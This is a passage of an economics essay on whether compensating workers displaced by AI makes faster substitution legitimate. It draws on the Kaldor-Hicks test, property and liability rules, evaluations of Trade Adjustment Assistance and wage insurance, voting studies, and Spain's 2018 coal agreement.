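# Does Compensating Displaced Workers Legitimize Faster AI Substitution?

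## Three ways compensation could legitimize substitution

Compensation for displaced workers is the money, training or other help that governments, employers and unions provide to people who lose jobs or regular work to a machine, a foreign producer or another place. Beginning in the 1940s, a royalty on phonograph records financed work for musicians in the United States. Employers on the West Coast docks bought out restrictive work rules in 1960, and in 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for workers who lose jobs to imports. Since 2023, contracts for film and television actors have set terms for digital replicas, computer-made copies of an actor's voice or likeness that can perform in the actor's place.

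Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the debate over compensating displaced workers because it could take over work in many occupations at once. Research on how much displacement to expect was still inconclusive in March 2026, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Substitution means using a machine or AI system for work that a person was doing or that an employer would have hired a person to do. Many people think substitution becomes legitimate, and can properly go faster, once the losers receive something for their loss.

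"Legitimate" can refer to fairness, acceptance or pace. Payment makes substitution fair if a worker who has lost a job and received the money has no remaining complaint. Whether payment wins people's agreement is a separate question of fact, since a union may sign a poor settlement because it expects to lose anyway, and voters may reject a generous one. Payment could also speed up substitution by softening resistance, or slow it down by making each replacement more expensive for the employer. Equitable Growth names moral obligation and fear of a political backlash as possible motives of the Americans who designed help for workers hurt by trade. Those motives correspond to fairness and acceptance, but neither determines how fast the change should go.

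### The Kaldor-Hicks test

Economists have a standard way to judge a change that helps some people and hurts others, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who published versions of it in 1939. Such changes had become hard to judge because most economists no longer believed anyone could measure one person's satisfaction against another's. Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, the British restrictions on imported grain. Repeal made bread cheaper and landowners poorer. *Welfare Economics*, an encyclopedia article, explains that the economist Roy Harrod had argued in 1938 that the community's gain exceeded the landlords' loss only on the assumption that everyone counted equally, which critics thought economists had no business assuming.

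Kaldor replied that nobody needed to make the comparison. A reform passes his test if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. In money terms, the winners' gain G must be greater than the losers' loss L. Kaldor considered it "a political question" whether the landlords should actually receive anything, as *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law quotes from his 1939 note.

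If the winners from a change actually pay the losers in full, the change makes someone better off and no one worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement, and nobody has a self-interested reason to oppose it. The Kaldor-Hicks test requires only that such a payment be possible. A change that costs a worker $100,000 and brings other people $150,000 therefore passes, even if the worker is never paid. In a rough draft, Lozada (2021), an economist at the University of Utah, gives theft as an example. If a thief values an object more than its owner does and is rich enough to have bought it at the owner's price, the theft passes the test (setting aside its effect on other people's incentives), although the owner gets nothing.

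Hicks saw the gap. He wrote in the closing pages of Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*|

 that reformers had usually pushed their changes through amid a clash of interests and paid nobody, so that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims". He did not conclude that losers should always receive payment. That was a question of distribution, on which he thought no principle could command general agreement, and in a footnote he treated inventions as a special case. Inventions are an ordinary risk, people ought to allow for them, and this was "probably a decisive consideration" against compensating those who lose by them. The footnote is a serious argument against paying workers whom machines displace, but it depends on the worker having been able to foresee the machine and prepare for it. That is easier to believe of an investor who can hold many shares than of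 a worker with one trade. Hicks himself warned that anyone who always treated the argument as decisive would weaken the case for pursuing efficiency in other ways.

His practical advice was to consider every reform together with some compensation, and to count the cost of that compensation. Antràs, de Gortari and Itskhoki (2016), in *Globalization, Inequality and Welfare*, estimated both the losses from inequality and the cost of redistribution for American trade between 1979 and 2007. In their model, trade raises total income and inequality together, and the government can redistribute only through income taxes and transfers that discourage some work. In their preferred version, the rise in inequality offset about 20% of the gains from trade for a society that dislikes inequality, and the gains would have been about 15% larger if redistribution had not reduced output. These figures come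 from a stylized model of trade, so they do not carry over to AI, but they show that neither uncompensated losses nor the cost of compensating them is negligible.

The test can also give contradictory results. In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that when a change raises the output of one good and lowers the output of another, both the change and its reversal can pass. He proposed approving a change only if it passes and its reversal fails. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law notes that this problem does not arise when relative prices stay the same, which is roughly the case when one firm replaces one worker. Automation across a whole economy would shift relative prices a great deal, making a simple sum of dollar gains and losses much less reliable.

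### The right to refuse and the right to be paid

The Kaldor-Hicks test also leaves out who gets to decide. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gave lawyers a vocabulary for this question. It starts from an entitlement, which is the law's choice of who prevails when interests conflict, and then asks how the law protects it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder agrees to. Under a liability rule, someone else may take or destroy the entitlement by paying a value that a court or other public body sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. An entitlement is inalienable when the law does not let the holder sell it. A single house can fall under all three rules. A buyer needs the owner's consent, the government can take the house for a road if it pays, and a sale by an owner too drunk to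 understand it does not count.

A worker with a property rule over her job, voice or likeness can refuse to be replaced by a machine, while a liability rule entitles her only to money if she is replaced. An employee who can be dismissed at will without severance has neither protection. Lozada contrasts American landowners, whom the Constitution entitles to compensation when government action takes their property, with people who lose their jobs to government action, whom no similar provision covers.

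A right to refuse protects an owner more strongly than a liability rule does, but it can let holdouts block a sale that would benefit everyone. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of a tract of land owned by 1,000 people, each of whom values a parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in all. The 100,000 people of a nearby town would pay an average of $100 each, or $10 million, to have a park there. Everyone could gain from a sale, but each owner knows the town would pay up to $2 million more than the land is worth to its owners. If enough of them hold out for a share of that surplus, the price passes $10 million and there is no park. A public body can solve this problem by setting the price and compelling the sale. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) describes the same mechanism, in which the person who values the entitlement more can force the transfer and pay damages afterwards, without negotiating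 first. A workplace that can install a new system only if every employee signs has the same holdout problem.

The drawback of a liability rule is that officials may set the wrong price. If a landowner says his parcel is worth $12,000 to him when his neighbors sold for $10,000, he may be bluffing, or he may love the place. An assessor can measure a worker's lost wages far more easily than the value she puts on her craft, her colleagues or her standing in her town.

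A right to refuse is also only as valuable as the alternatives left to the person who refuses. An actor's right to decline a digital replica does not protect him from being replaced. He may still lose the part to someone who agrees to a replica, or to a synthetic performer, an AI-generated figure that does not recognizably copy any real person.

### Who might receive the money

Three kinds of people can have a claim, and arrangements that pay one of them often miss the others.

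Compensation could go to the person copied, such as an audiobook narrator who licenses her voice. The usual payment is a licensing royalty, which buys permission to use a work, voice, likeness or performance and is often paid per use. Her consent settles matters between her and the company but does nothing for the other narrators who would have read the books that the copy now reads. Calabresi and Melamed discuss a close parallel, in which a landowner sells to a polluter and the neighbors' land loses value. The neighbors could in theory pay the owner not to sell, but there are too many of them to organize, and each would rather let the others pay. The law can tax the sale by the amount of the neighbors' loss or forbid it.

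Equitable Growth argues that losing a job, an income and a position in the community is a distinct kind of harm, which gives a reason to treat displaced workers differently from people who were always poor. It adds that adjustment programs mostly address large, lasting losses that fall on an identifiable group.

The newcomer never gets hired because machines were already doing the work when she left school. She has no layoff notice, no old wage from which to calculate a payment, and no job she could refuse to give up, so programs built around job loss don't cover her. A substitution fee, which an employer owes each time it uses a machine in place of a person, could at least slow the loss of the jobs she would have applied for, even if none of the money reached her.

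### Two workers and four regimes

An invented case shows how the result depends on where the compensation comes from and whether workers can refuse. A firm employs two workers, A and B. Replacing A with a machine would save the firm $150,000 over five years, after paying for the machine, and replacing B would save $50,000. Either worker, if replaced, would lose $100,000 over those years through unemployment and lower pay. Replacing A therefore passes the Kaldor-Hicks test by $50,000, and replacing B fails it by the same amount. The table compares each regime with leaving both workers in place.

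| Regime | Who loses the job | Firm | Worker A | Worker B | Taxpayers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | A and B | +$200,000 | −$100,000 | −$100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Firm pays $100,000 per replacement | A | +$50,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | +$50,000 |
| Taxpayers pay $100,000 per replacement | A and B | +$200,000 | $0 | $0 | −$200,000 | $0 |
| Worker may refuse | A | $0 to +$50,000 | $0 to +$50,000 | $0 | $0 | +$50,000 |

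If the firm pays no compensation, it replaces both workers, because each replacement saves it money. The combined net gain is zero only because the net gain from replacing A happens to equal the net loss from replacing B. If replacing B had saved $60,000, an official judging the two replacements together would have counted $210,000 of gains against $200,000 of losses and approved both, even though replacing B would still have caused a net loss of $40,000.

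A firm that must compensate the workers it replaces will replace them only if it saves more than it pays. If the payment equals the worker's loss, the firm's decision matches the Kaldor-Hicks test, so it replaces A with full compensation and keeps B. Any payment between $50,000 and $150,000 leads to the same decisions, though A comes out ahead or behind depending on the amount. Severance of $40,000 would be too low, because the firm would replace B and gain $10,000 while B would be $60,000 short. At $160,000 the firm would keep both workers, even though replacing A passes the test.

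Payment from general taxation leaves both workers whole, as the firm's payment would, but it doesn't change the firm's calculation. The firm replaces B to save $50,000 and the public pays $100,000 to compensate B, a net loss of $50,000 before counting the cost of raising the tax. If each dollar of tax costs the economy another 20 cents in discouraged work, the two payments together cost another $40,000. The workers may have no complaint, but taxpayers have paid $200,000 so that the firm could gain the same amount. Fairness to the worker depends on what the worker receives, while the pace of substitution depends on what the firm pays, so a program can get one right and ignore the other. Tax funding might even speed substitution up, if workers who expect to be made whole stop resisting it.

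With a right to refuse, A and the firm can agree on any price between $100,000 and $150,000. B stays, because B will not leave for less than $100,000 and the firm will not offer more than $50,000. The firm replaces the same worker as under firm-funded payment, but A can bargain for part of the gain instead of merely breaking even. The two regimes can lead to different replacement decisions when A values the job for more than its wages. If A would not leave for less than $160,000, a firm that owes a fixed $100,000 replaces A anyway, leaving A $60,000 worse off by A's own valuation. The right to refuse keeps A in the job, which is also the better outcome under the Kaldor-Hicks test once A's full loss is counted.

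The example leaves out gains and losses outside the firm. Suppose that replacing B also lowered prices, and that customers gained $70,000 on top of the firm's $50,000 saving. The total gain would be $120,000, more than B's loss, yet a firm that had to pay $100,000 itself would still keep B. Compensating B from taxes gives the better result in this case, which is the best economic reason for public funding. But a firm that pays only its own former employees also ignores losses to others, such as shops that lose trade when a nearby plant closes, so it can replace workers even when the total loss exceeds the gain.

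The example also covers a single decision with known savings and losses, whereas in formal economic models of the pace of automation, workers find new jobs over time. It also leaves out people who have not yet been hired. A firm that would owe $100,000 for replacing B can wait to install the machine until B retires. It then displaces nobody and owes nothing, and the person who would have applied for B's job has no one to claim compensation from.

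## Trade Adjustment Assistance: who was paid and what it did for them

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was a federal program that gave income support and retraining to American workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. These workers lost their jobs to imports rather than machines, but no other American program for displaced workers has as long a history or as many studies behind it. TAA resembled the arrangement in which taxpayers compensate workers A and B, in that the public paid, the companies that moved production abroad or bought from foreign suppliers owed no fee, and the workers had no power to refuse.

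### The price of lower tariffs

In 1954, David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers, proposed help for workers hurt by trade. He was serving on a commission that President Eisenhower created to study international economic policy, and the commission rejected the idea by 16 votes to 1. John F. Kennedy took it up as a senator and again in his 1960 presidential campaign, and it helped him win organized labor's endorsement. As president he wanted to lower tariffs, and he offered adjustment assistance as part of the bargain. The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 included both.

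Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, allowances and unemployment insurance together could replace up to 75 percent of a worker's old wage for a year, and for another 26 weeks if the worker was in the free training. But to qualify, workers had to show that imports had risen because of a trade agreement and that those imports were the major cause of their job loss. Congress had tightened this wording during negotiations, and the Tariff Commission, which judged the claims, interpreted it even more strictly. Equitable Growth reports that none of the 26 applications filed in the first six years succeeded, and that the first approvals came only in November 1969, seven years after the program began. By the 1970s, unions that had supported lower tariffs were calling the program "burial insurance", meaning a small payment instead of protection for the job.

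The Trade Act of 1974 loosened the eligibility test, raised benefits and required decisions within 60 days. The government then approved help for 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980. In 1981 Congress cut the allowances at President Reagan's request, and his administration approved fewer than 15 percent of petitions that year and the next, down from 81 percent in 1980. Far fewer workers applied after that, perhaps because many thought the program no longer existed.

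Coverage tended to widen when a president needed votes for a trade bill. The North American Free Trade Agreement extended it to workers whose plants moved to Mexico or Canada, and the 2002 trade law extended it to suppliers of component parts. The 2009 stimulus law made the largest expansion since the 1970s, covering service workers for the first time. About 280,000 workers gained coverage in fiscal 2010, the most in any year since 1980. Congress let the program lapse in 2022. As of March 2026, it served only workers whom the Labor Department had approved before the lapse, and the second Trump administration had proposed closing it.

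### From petition to payment

Workers, their employer, their union or a public job center could petition the Labor Department on behalf of a group of workers, usually at one plant. An investigator then decided whether foreign competition had contributed significantly to the layoffs. Approval, known as certification, covered everyone the plant laid off from about a year before the petition until two years after the decision.

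*The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet 2012) reports that under the 2002 law, the state then obtained a list of workers from the employer and wrote to them. Each worker had to come in and establish individual eligibility. To keep the income support, a worker also had to enroll in training within 8 weeks of certification or 16 weeks of the layoff, whichever came later, or get a waiver.

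The main cash benefit matched the worker's weekly unemployment benefit and started when that ran out. Unemployment insurance usually lasted 26 weeks, and this benefit lasted another 26. Workers in full-time training could draw up to 52 weeks more, for a total of about two years of income. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses an average unemployment payment of about $5,000 a quarter, roughly two-fifths of the $11,900 a quarter that the workers it studies had earned earlier. Tying the longer support to training gave workers a reason to sign up for a course even if they doubted it would help them.

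A worker who lost a job to a machine had no claim under TAA unless trade was also to blame. Imports and automation often hit the same firm at the same time, and Hyman and colleagues note that investigators needed considerable discretion to tell the two apart. Equitable Growth's main criticism is that officials spent more effort excluding ineligible workers than enrolling eligible ones. In 1973, President Nixon proposed phasing out TAA and paying better unemployment benefits to everyone. Equitable Growth similarly argues that, as AI displaces workers, most of the help should go to all displaced workers, with a supplement for those who suffer some special harm. It considers it perverse to help someone who loses a well-paid job to AI much more than a low-wage worker laid off for some other reason.

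### How many workers it reached

The program's hardest test came after China joined the World Trade Organization. Equitable Growth cites an estimate by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson that Chinese competition eliminated a total of as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. At 130,000 workers a year, TAA would have needed about 15 years to cover 2 million people, and some of the workers it covered had lost their jobs to imports from other countries.

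Coverage also overstates what workers received. D'Amico and Schochet found that only about half of eligible workers got a significant service, meaning training, income support, wage insurance, the health insurance tax credit or another allowance. About half of these, or about a quarter of all eligible workers, entered training that TAA paid for.

Trade Adjustment Assistance spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers between 2009 and 2022, or about $27,000 each, according to Hyman and colleagues. Annual spending stayed below $1 billion because few workers took part. Towns around closed plants received even less. A loan and grant program for places hurt by the North American Free Trade Agreement received less than $45 million in all and took more than three years to start paying out.

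### Participants against matched workers

The Labor Department commissioned the best-known evaluation from two research firms, Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates. Every certified worker was entitled to benefits, so the researchers could not randomly choose who received them. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) instead compared participants in 26 states with people who had claimed unemployment insurance but did not qualify for TAA. The researchers looked for manufacturing workers from the same local areas who had lost jobs at about the same time, mostly in 2005 and 2006, and who resembled the participants in age, education, past earnings and many other respects. They followed both groups for four years through two telephone surveys.

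TAA led people to train. About 66 percent of participants received some education or training, compared with 27 percent of the comparison group, and they spent an average of 49 weeks on it, compared with 6. By the end, 51 percent had earned a credential, compared with 21 percent. But in the fourth year participants earned about $3,300 less than the comparison workers, although the two groups worked about the same number of weeks. Only 37 percent of participants who had trained for an occupation and had a job in the fourth year were working in that occupation. Younger participants had caught up with their counterparts by the middle of the third year, but older participants never did.

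D'Amico and Schochet report that the evaluation found a net loss to society of $53,802 per TAA participant, before counting any benefits from trade. Participants lost $26,837 of that because their benefits did not make up for lower earnings, and everyone else lost $26,965. To come out ahead, participants would have had to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the comparison group from the fifth year until retirement.

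The evaluators added that if TAA made it even modestly easier to pass free-trade laws, the benefits of that trade would outweigh the program's costs. On that reasoning, a program that does little for workers can still be worth its cost because it makes further displacement politically possible. The $53,802 figure doesn't measure whether TAA softened opposition to trade, which is a question about votes and demands for protection.

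Critics of the program treated the evaluation as decisive. Muhlhausen (2013), in *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, puts the total earnings gap at $37,133 over four years and urges Congress to let the program expire. He also cites three earlier studies that found no wage gain from taking part, though two of them found that trainees were more likely to get a job. In one, 83.9 percent of trainees found work, against 73.7 percent of a comparison group. His argument is strongest on value for money, since a worker who spends a year and a half out of the labor market to learn a trade needs a better wage afterwards to make up for the lost earnings.

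### Lenient and strict investigators

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, approximated a random trial. Cases were assigned to Labor Department investigators almost by chance, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others, even for layoffs in the same industry. Two similar groups of laid-off workers could therefore have quite different odds of getting help. If workers whose cases went to lenient investigators later earned more, TAA is the likely reason, because nothing else about the workers should differ systematically.

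Hyman linked 20 years of petitions to Census earnings records for about 300,000 workers. Those who took up benefits gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while training, but over ten years they earned about $50,000 more than similar workers who had not retrained. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In areas with high unemployment, retrained workers were also much more likely to change industry or move to a different local labor market.

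The annual advantage shrank over time and had disappeared by the tenth year. Hyman suspects that the skills became obsolete. Part of his evidence is that the advantage faded only in states where training was short. The average package for two years cost the program about $50,000 per worker ($20,000 for training and $30,000 in extended unemployment benefits), about as much as the worker gained. Hyman estimates the annual return on this money at between zero and 9.1 percent. He regards that as a lower bound, partly because his data do not show which eligible workers used the program, so those who did not use it lower the measured gain.

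His method also reveals an unfairness in the program. If an investigator's temperament could decide whether a worker got help worth tens of thousands of dollars, two people with the same loss and the same claim could receive very different compensation.

### Why the two evaluations disagree

The length of the follow-up explains part of the gap. Participants in the matched study spent an average of 80 weeks in the program, which left them a little over two years to benefit before the follow-up ended. About half of the trainees also finished their courses after the Great Recession had begun, while most of the comparison workers had looked for jobs earlier, in a better market. Muhlhausen answers that the recession probably lowered earnings in both groups, as the evaluators said. That is true, but it would have done more harm to the group still looking for work.

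Neither point explains the size of the early losses. Hyman found that training cost workers about $10,000 in earnings, while the matched study found a shortfall of about $37,000 over four years. This difference more likely comes from the choice of comparison workers. TAA income support began only after unemployment insurance ran out, and more than 90 percent of participants drew it, so most had already been out of work for about six months. The comparison group included people who had found a job within weeks. Muhlhausen reports that 82.6 percent of participants used up their unemployment benefits, against 45.3 percent of the comparison group.

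Schochet and colleagues tested this by matching participants only with people who had also used up their benefits. The results improved. Participants earned about as much as the comparison group in the fourth year, and the trainees among them were 11.3 percentage points more likely to have a job in the final quarter. The researchers consider these results an upper bound, because the prospect of TAA money may have encouraged some people to stay unemployed. In that case, leaving people who found jobs quickly out of the comparison group hides a harmful effect of the program.

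Hyman's design avoids the problem, since unemployed workers did not choose their investigators. His result describes only workers whose petitions a strict investigator would have rejected and a lenient one approved, and the clearest cases of trade displacement may have responded differently. It is still the better evidence on whether retraining raised earnings, because it does not depend on the researchers having measured every relevant difference between people. It supports the conclusion that retraining raised earnings for several years but not permanently.

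### Wage insurance

Wage insurance paid older workers to return to work instead of retraining. It began as a small pilot in 2002 and took its lasting form in 2009. A displaced worker aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job received half the difference between the old and new wages for up to two years. Someone who went from $50,000 to $40,000 a year got an extra $5,000 a year. A worker could receive at most $10,000 in total, and anyone earning more than $50,000 in the new job got nothing. The limits were slightly higher from 2009 to 2011.

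The subsidy adds to the income from any new job, which gives unemployed workers reason to search harder and accept lower offers. Both help them return to work sooner, which matters because employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work longer. The risk is that workers settle for poor jobs and are stuck in them when the payments end.

Hyman and colleagues used the age limit to compare workers laid off just before and just after turning 50. The two groups are much alike, except that only the older one can claim wage insurance immediately. But the rules for federal disability benefits also loosen at 50, and some people stop working. To separate the two effects, the researchers looked at workers whose TAA petitions had failed, who crossed the same disability threshold but could not get wage insurance. In all, they studied 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms.

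Two years after the layoff, among workers with approved petitions, those just over 50 were 8.8 percentage points more likely to have a job than those just under 50. Among workers with rejected petitions, those just over 50 were 7.7 points less likely. The difference, about 16.5 points, is the estimated effect of wage insurance. The estimates range from 8 to 17 points over the first two years, and the effect is close to zero by the end of the fourth. Equitable Growth gives the same range as "8 percent to 17 percent", which would be a much smaller effect. If half the workers would have had jobs without the program, an increase of 8 to 17 percent would be only 4 to 8.5 percentage points.

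Over four years, eligible workers earned $18,260 more, excluding the subsidy, than workers just under 50, who earned $68,630. About two-thirds of the gain came from spending more time employed. They found their first new job about three months sooner, and the study found no sign that those jobs paid less or that workers left them sooner. Eligible workers were no more likely to move into a different industry, which early supporters of wage insurance had hoped they would do.

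Much of the $18,260 depends on the comparison with workers whose petitions were rejected. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, includes a chart in which the over-50s with rejected petitions fall about $14,000 behind by the end of the fourth year. That leaves a gain of about $4,000 among workers with approved petitions. The $18,260 figure is right if the disability rules affected both groups equally, but the gain would be closer to $4,000 if the rules did not affect approved workers at all. The researchers' best evidence for the higher figure comes from age 55, when the disability rules loosen again and wage insurance does not change. At that age, employment fell among workers with approved petitions by about as much as it had fallen at 50 among those with rejected ones.

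An earlier study by the same three economists and a fourth colleague, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), found smaller benefits from wage insurance. It followed 2,030 displaced workers in Virginia and compared those aged 50 to 54 with those aged 45 to 49. The older group went back to work faster, but after three years its employment was no higher and its earnings were slightly lower. The 2024 paper attributes this to the cruder comparison, which hides some of the benefit because earnings after a layoff fall with age anyway.

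The program also appears to have paid for itself. The 2024 study estimates that the government gained $10,818 per eligible worker through extra taxes and lower unemployment benefits, and spent about $2,970 on the subsidy and $149 on administration. Compensation need not be a net cost to taxpayers if it gets people back to work.

Even the most successful part of TAA, however, fell far short of fully compensating workers. The displaced workers in the study had earned about $45,000 a year before their layoff, or $180,000 over four years. Workers just under 50 earned $68,630 in the four years after it, a loss of more than $110,000. An extra $18,260 makes up about a sixth of that loss.

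### Help that does not work and help that does not arrive

A program for displaced workers can fail because the help does little good or because it never reaches most of the people who need it. To find out whether the help works, researchers need to compare recipients with similar people who went without it. Studying participants is not enough to measure the program's reach, which also requires a count of everyone who lost a job, including those who never filed a petition.

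The failures also call for different remedies. If the help does not work, the government should replace it or stop paying for it, which is what Muhlhausen recommended. If the help does not reach workers, closing the program makes the problem worse, and the government should make the help easier to get. Equitable Growth favors presumptive eligibility, in which workers in high-risk occupations would qualify automatically when they lost their jobs, and firm deadlines for approval, since many TAA recipients waited months or years after a layoff for services. Hyman's results weaken the case that the help did not work, and the coverage figures for the 2000s are strong evidence that it did not reach workers.

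Wage insurance helped the workers who received it but reached few people. Only about 30,000 received it between 2009 and 2021, and in one survey only 53 percent of eligible workers had heard of it. Small details of the rules also kept people out. The 2002 pilot required workers to find a new job within 26 weeks, and few collected. Under the later rules, more than 40 percent of the eligible workers who found jobs took longer than 26 weeks. A Canadian experiment with the same deadline for finding full-time work had modest effects, and a German program that required people to apply before starting the new job drew few participants.

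If access were widened, the program's effects would also need to be tested again. Fewer than 0.3 percent of new unemployment claimants were eligible for TAA wage insurance, and employers did not know which applicants had it, so they had no reason to offer lower pay because of it. Employers would know about a program for millions of people and might cut the wages they offered, expecting the government to make up half the difference. Subsidized workers might also take jobs that other unemployed people would have found. Hyman and colleagues warn that their cost calculation applies only to a small program.

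## Whether compensation changed votes on trade and coal

If Trade Adjustment Assistance was a net loss to society, as some evaluators concluded, it could justify its cost only by making trade agreements easier to pass. To do that, compensation had to win people's acceptance. Researchers have looked for that acceptance in how communities voted after layoffs and how often their industries asked for protection from imports.

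### Layoffs and the vote for president

Margalit (2011), in *Costly Jobs*, used eight years of petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance to identify where foreign competition had eliminated jobs, and compared them with presidential votes in more than 3,000 counties. Voters punished President George W. Bush more in 2004 for jobs lost to foreign competition, especially to offshoring, than for jobs lost in other ways. The penalty was small. Bush's vote share fell by about 0.09 percentage points for each additional 1 percent of a county's workforce that had petitioned for aid. Even in a county where one worker in ten had petitioned, his share would have fallen by less than a point, not counting any votes he lost because of higher unemployment. The result held when Margalit controlled for each county's mix of industries and its casualties in Iraq.

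The penalty was also smaller where the government had approved aid for more of the harmed workers. Voters may have blamed the president less when workers got aid, but approvals were not random. Between December 2000 and November 2004, the Labor Department approved about 90 percent of petitions from makers of men's and boys' clothing, 57 percent from makers of motor vehicles and parts, and 50 percent from makers of metalworking machinery. Clothing towns and car towns differ in other ways too, such as the strength of their unions. Petitions from Republican-voting states have also been more likely to succeed, other things being equal, so some counties that won aid might have kept supporting Bush without it.

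Donald Trump's 2016 campaign was a more direct test of feeling about trade, because he ran against trade agreements. Ritchie and You's *Trump and trade* (2021) found that more aid to workers harmed by trade was associated with less support for him in both the primaries and the general election. Again, other factors may explain the link. Union locals filed about 12 percent of all petitions for aid between 1991 and 2019 and helped with others, so aid may have gone to places where unions were already steering members toward the Democrats. Kim and Pelc's *Who Gets Compensated Following Trade Liberalization?* found that fewer workers petition where legislators disparage the program, and voters in those places may already have been more inclined to support Trump.

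### Slow decisions and unwelcome news

Balcazar and Lee (2025), in *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*, avoided much of this problem by adapting Hyman's method to compare investigators' speed instead of their leniency. The law gave Labor Department investigators 40 days to decide a petition, but in 2009 they took 153 days on average, and some were consistently much slower than others.

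In the quarter of counties with the strongest unions, about 100 extra days of delay in deciding petitions was associated with a rise of 2.8 points in the Republican presidential vote between 2008 and 2016, or 3 points measured from 2012. The rise was about the same whether the government eventually approved or denied the petitions. Balcazar and Lee think unions spread the news of the delays, and surveys of more than 200,000 people fit that explanation. About 72 days of delay was associated with a 4.4-point increase in disapproval of the president among union members, with no comparable change among non-members.

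This study has the best design among the county studies, but it measures the effect of delays, not of aid. It shows that a badly run program can lose a government votes, but not whether a well-run one wins them. The delays had no significant effect on opinions about trade policy. A 3-point swing is large for a program that reached few workers, so most people who changed their votes must have heard about the delays secondhand.

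Prompt aid can lose votes too. Kim and Gulotty (2024), in *Electoral Rewards and Punishments for Trade Compensation*, studied the years from 1990 to 2007, when imports from China surged, and found that aid hurt incumbents in regions that the imports had barely touched. (Minju Kim is not the Kim of Kim and Pelc.) They argue that when the government certifies a layoff as trade-related, it tells the whole area that trade is destroying jobs there.

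Kim (2021) sets out the theory in the dissertation *Bureaucratic Behavior in the Political Economy of Trade*, and describes how the Labor Department announced approvals in press releases that named the country responsible. Local newspapers reprinted the releases. Kim also used differences in officials' leniency, and found that between 2000 and 2008 access to aid built electoral support in hard-hit areas but not elsewhere. People in a hard-hit town already know what trade has done, so the aid helps them without alarming them further. A program for workers displaced by AI could alarm voters in the same way if it announced awards in towns that had seen few such layoffs.

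All of these results describe places rather than individual voters. Bisbee, Wu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Small Dollar Donations and Globalization* that research on trade and politics often infers individual behavior from area-level results. A county's vote can shift because laid-off workers changed their minds or because their neighbors did. In surveys that followed the same Americans through the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections, people more exposed to trade layoffs became more protectionist, but their votes barely changed.

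### Aid in place of tariffs

Acceptance can also take the form of fewer demands for protection. Kim and Pelc (2021), in *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, mapped American demands for trade protection, such as antidumping duties (charges on imports sold at unfairly low prices). Among counties that had suffered similar trade shocks, those with a history of successful aid petitions made fewer demands. The pattern held within the steel industry, which often asks for these duties. Successful aid petitions also brought Democratic candidates significantly more votes.

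Kim and Pelc conclude that aid and protection are substitutes. Another explanation is that in some counties no one was left to ask for protection. Workers qualify for aid because their plant has shed jobs or closed, and a closed mill does not file for tariffs. Comparing steel counties only with one another doesn't rule this out, because two counties facing the same imports can have different numbers of surviving mills.

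If aid does replace protection, unions had grounds for calling the program "burial insurance". They charged that politicians used the payment as an excuse to avoid measures that would have saved the jobs.

President Gerald Ford's April 1976 decision on shoe imports fits that charge closely. American shoe manufacturers had asked for barriers against imports. The US International Trade Commission, which assesses such requests, found unanimously that imports were a substantial cause of serious injury to the industry, and five of its six commissioners recommended tariffs or quotas. Ford sided with the sixth, leaving tariffs as they were and promising shoe workers speedy consideration for cash benefits, retraining and help with moving. He reasoned that trade barriers would distort the economy too much, and they would certainly have raised prices for shoe buyers, but the workers had no say in the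 exchange of protection for aid.

Compensation also won little goodwill from labor. Equitable Growth quotes a 1971 verdict that the program had "failed to neutralize resistance to a liberal trade policy". The program had only recently begun approving petitions, so workers had seen little more than a promise of help. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, opposed the program for a time in the 1970s. Kapstein's *Trade Liberalization and the Politics of Trade Adjustment Assistance* describes how workers' early enthusiasm turned to skepticism because the program never fully covered their losses.

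The reply to the burial-insurance charge is that aid need not replace prevention. As president of the AFL-CIO, Richard Trumka demanded both stronger labor standards and more adjustment assistance in return for approving new trade deals, according to Andrew Dunn, a Harvard law student who writes on the labor-law site OnLabor. Dunn wants the same combination for AI, and suggests that states require an assessment of the effect on workers before a business installs an AI system and pay benefits to those it displaces. Equitable Growth likewise tells policymakers to limit displacement first, for instance by favoring AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them, and then to fund aid on the scale of the disruption without treating it as a bargaining chip.

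That is the right answer on fairness, but it leaves a political problem. Trade Adjustment Assistance depended on bargains over trade bills and lapsed once they had broken down. If aid for workers displaced by AI is not part of a bargain, legislators will need another reason to keep funding it.

### The Spanish coal agreement

Spain's government negotiated compensation before the jobs disappeared. When Pedro Sánchez's Socialist government took office in June 2018, coal mining employed fewer than 1,700 people and depended on state subsidies. A 2010 European Union decision allowed those subsidies only if uncompetitive mines closed by the end of 2018. After six weeks of talks with unions, mining companies and provincial governments, the Socialists reached a Just Transition Agreement in October 2018 to close 28 mines by the end of 2019.

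Miners over 48, or with 25 years of service, could retire early. Younger miners received €10,000, 35 days' pay for each year worked, and retraining for green industries. The government also committed €250 million to the mining areas through 2027, part of it for new businesses and environmental restoration. That commitment equals about €149,000 for each of the 1,677 jobs at risk, several times what Trade Adjustment Assistance spent per participant.

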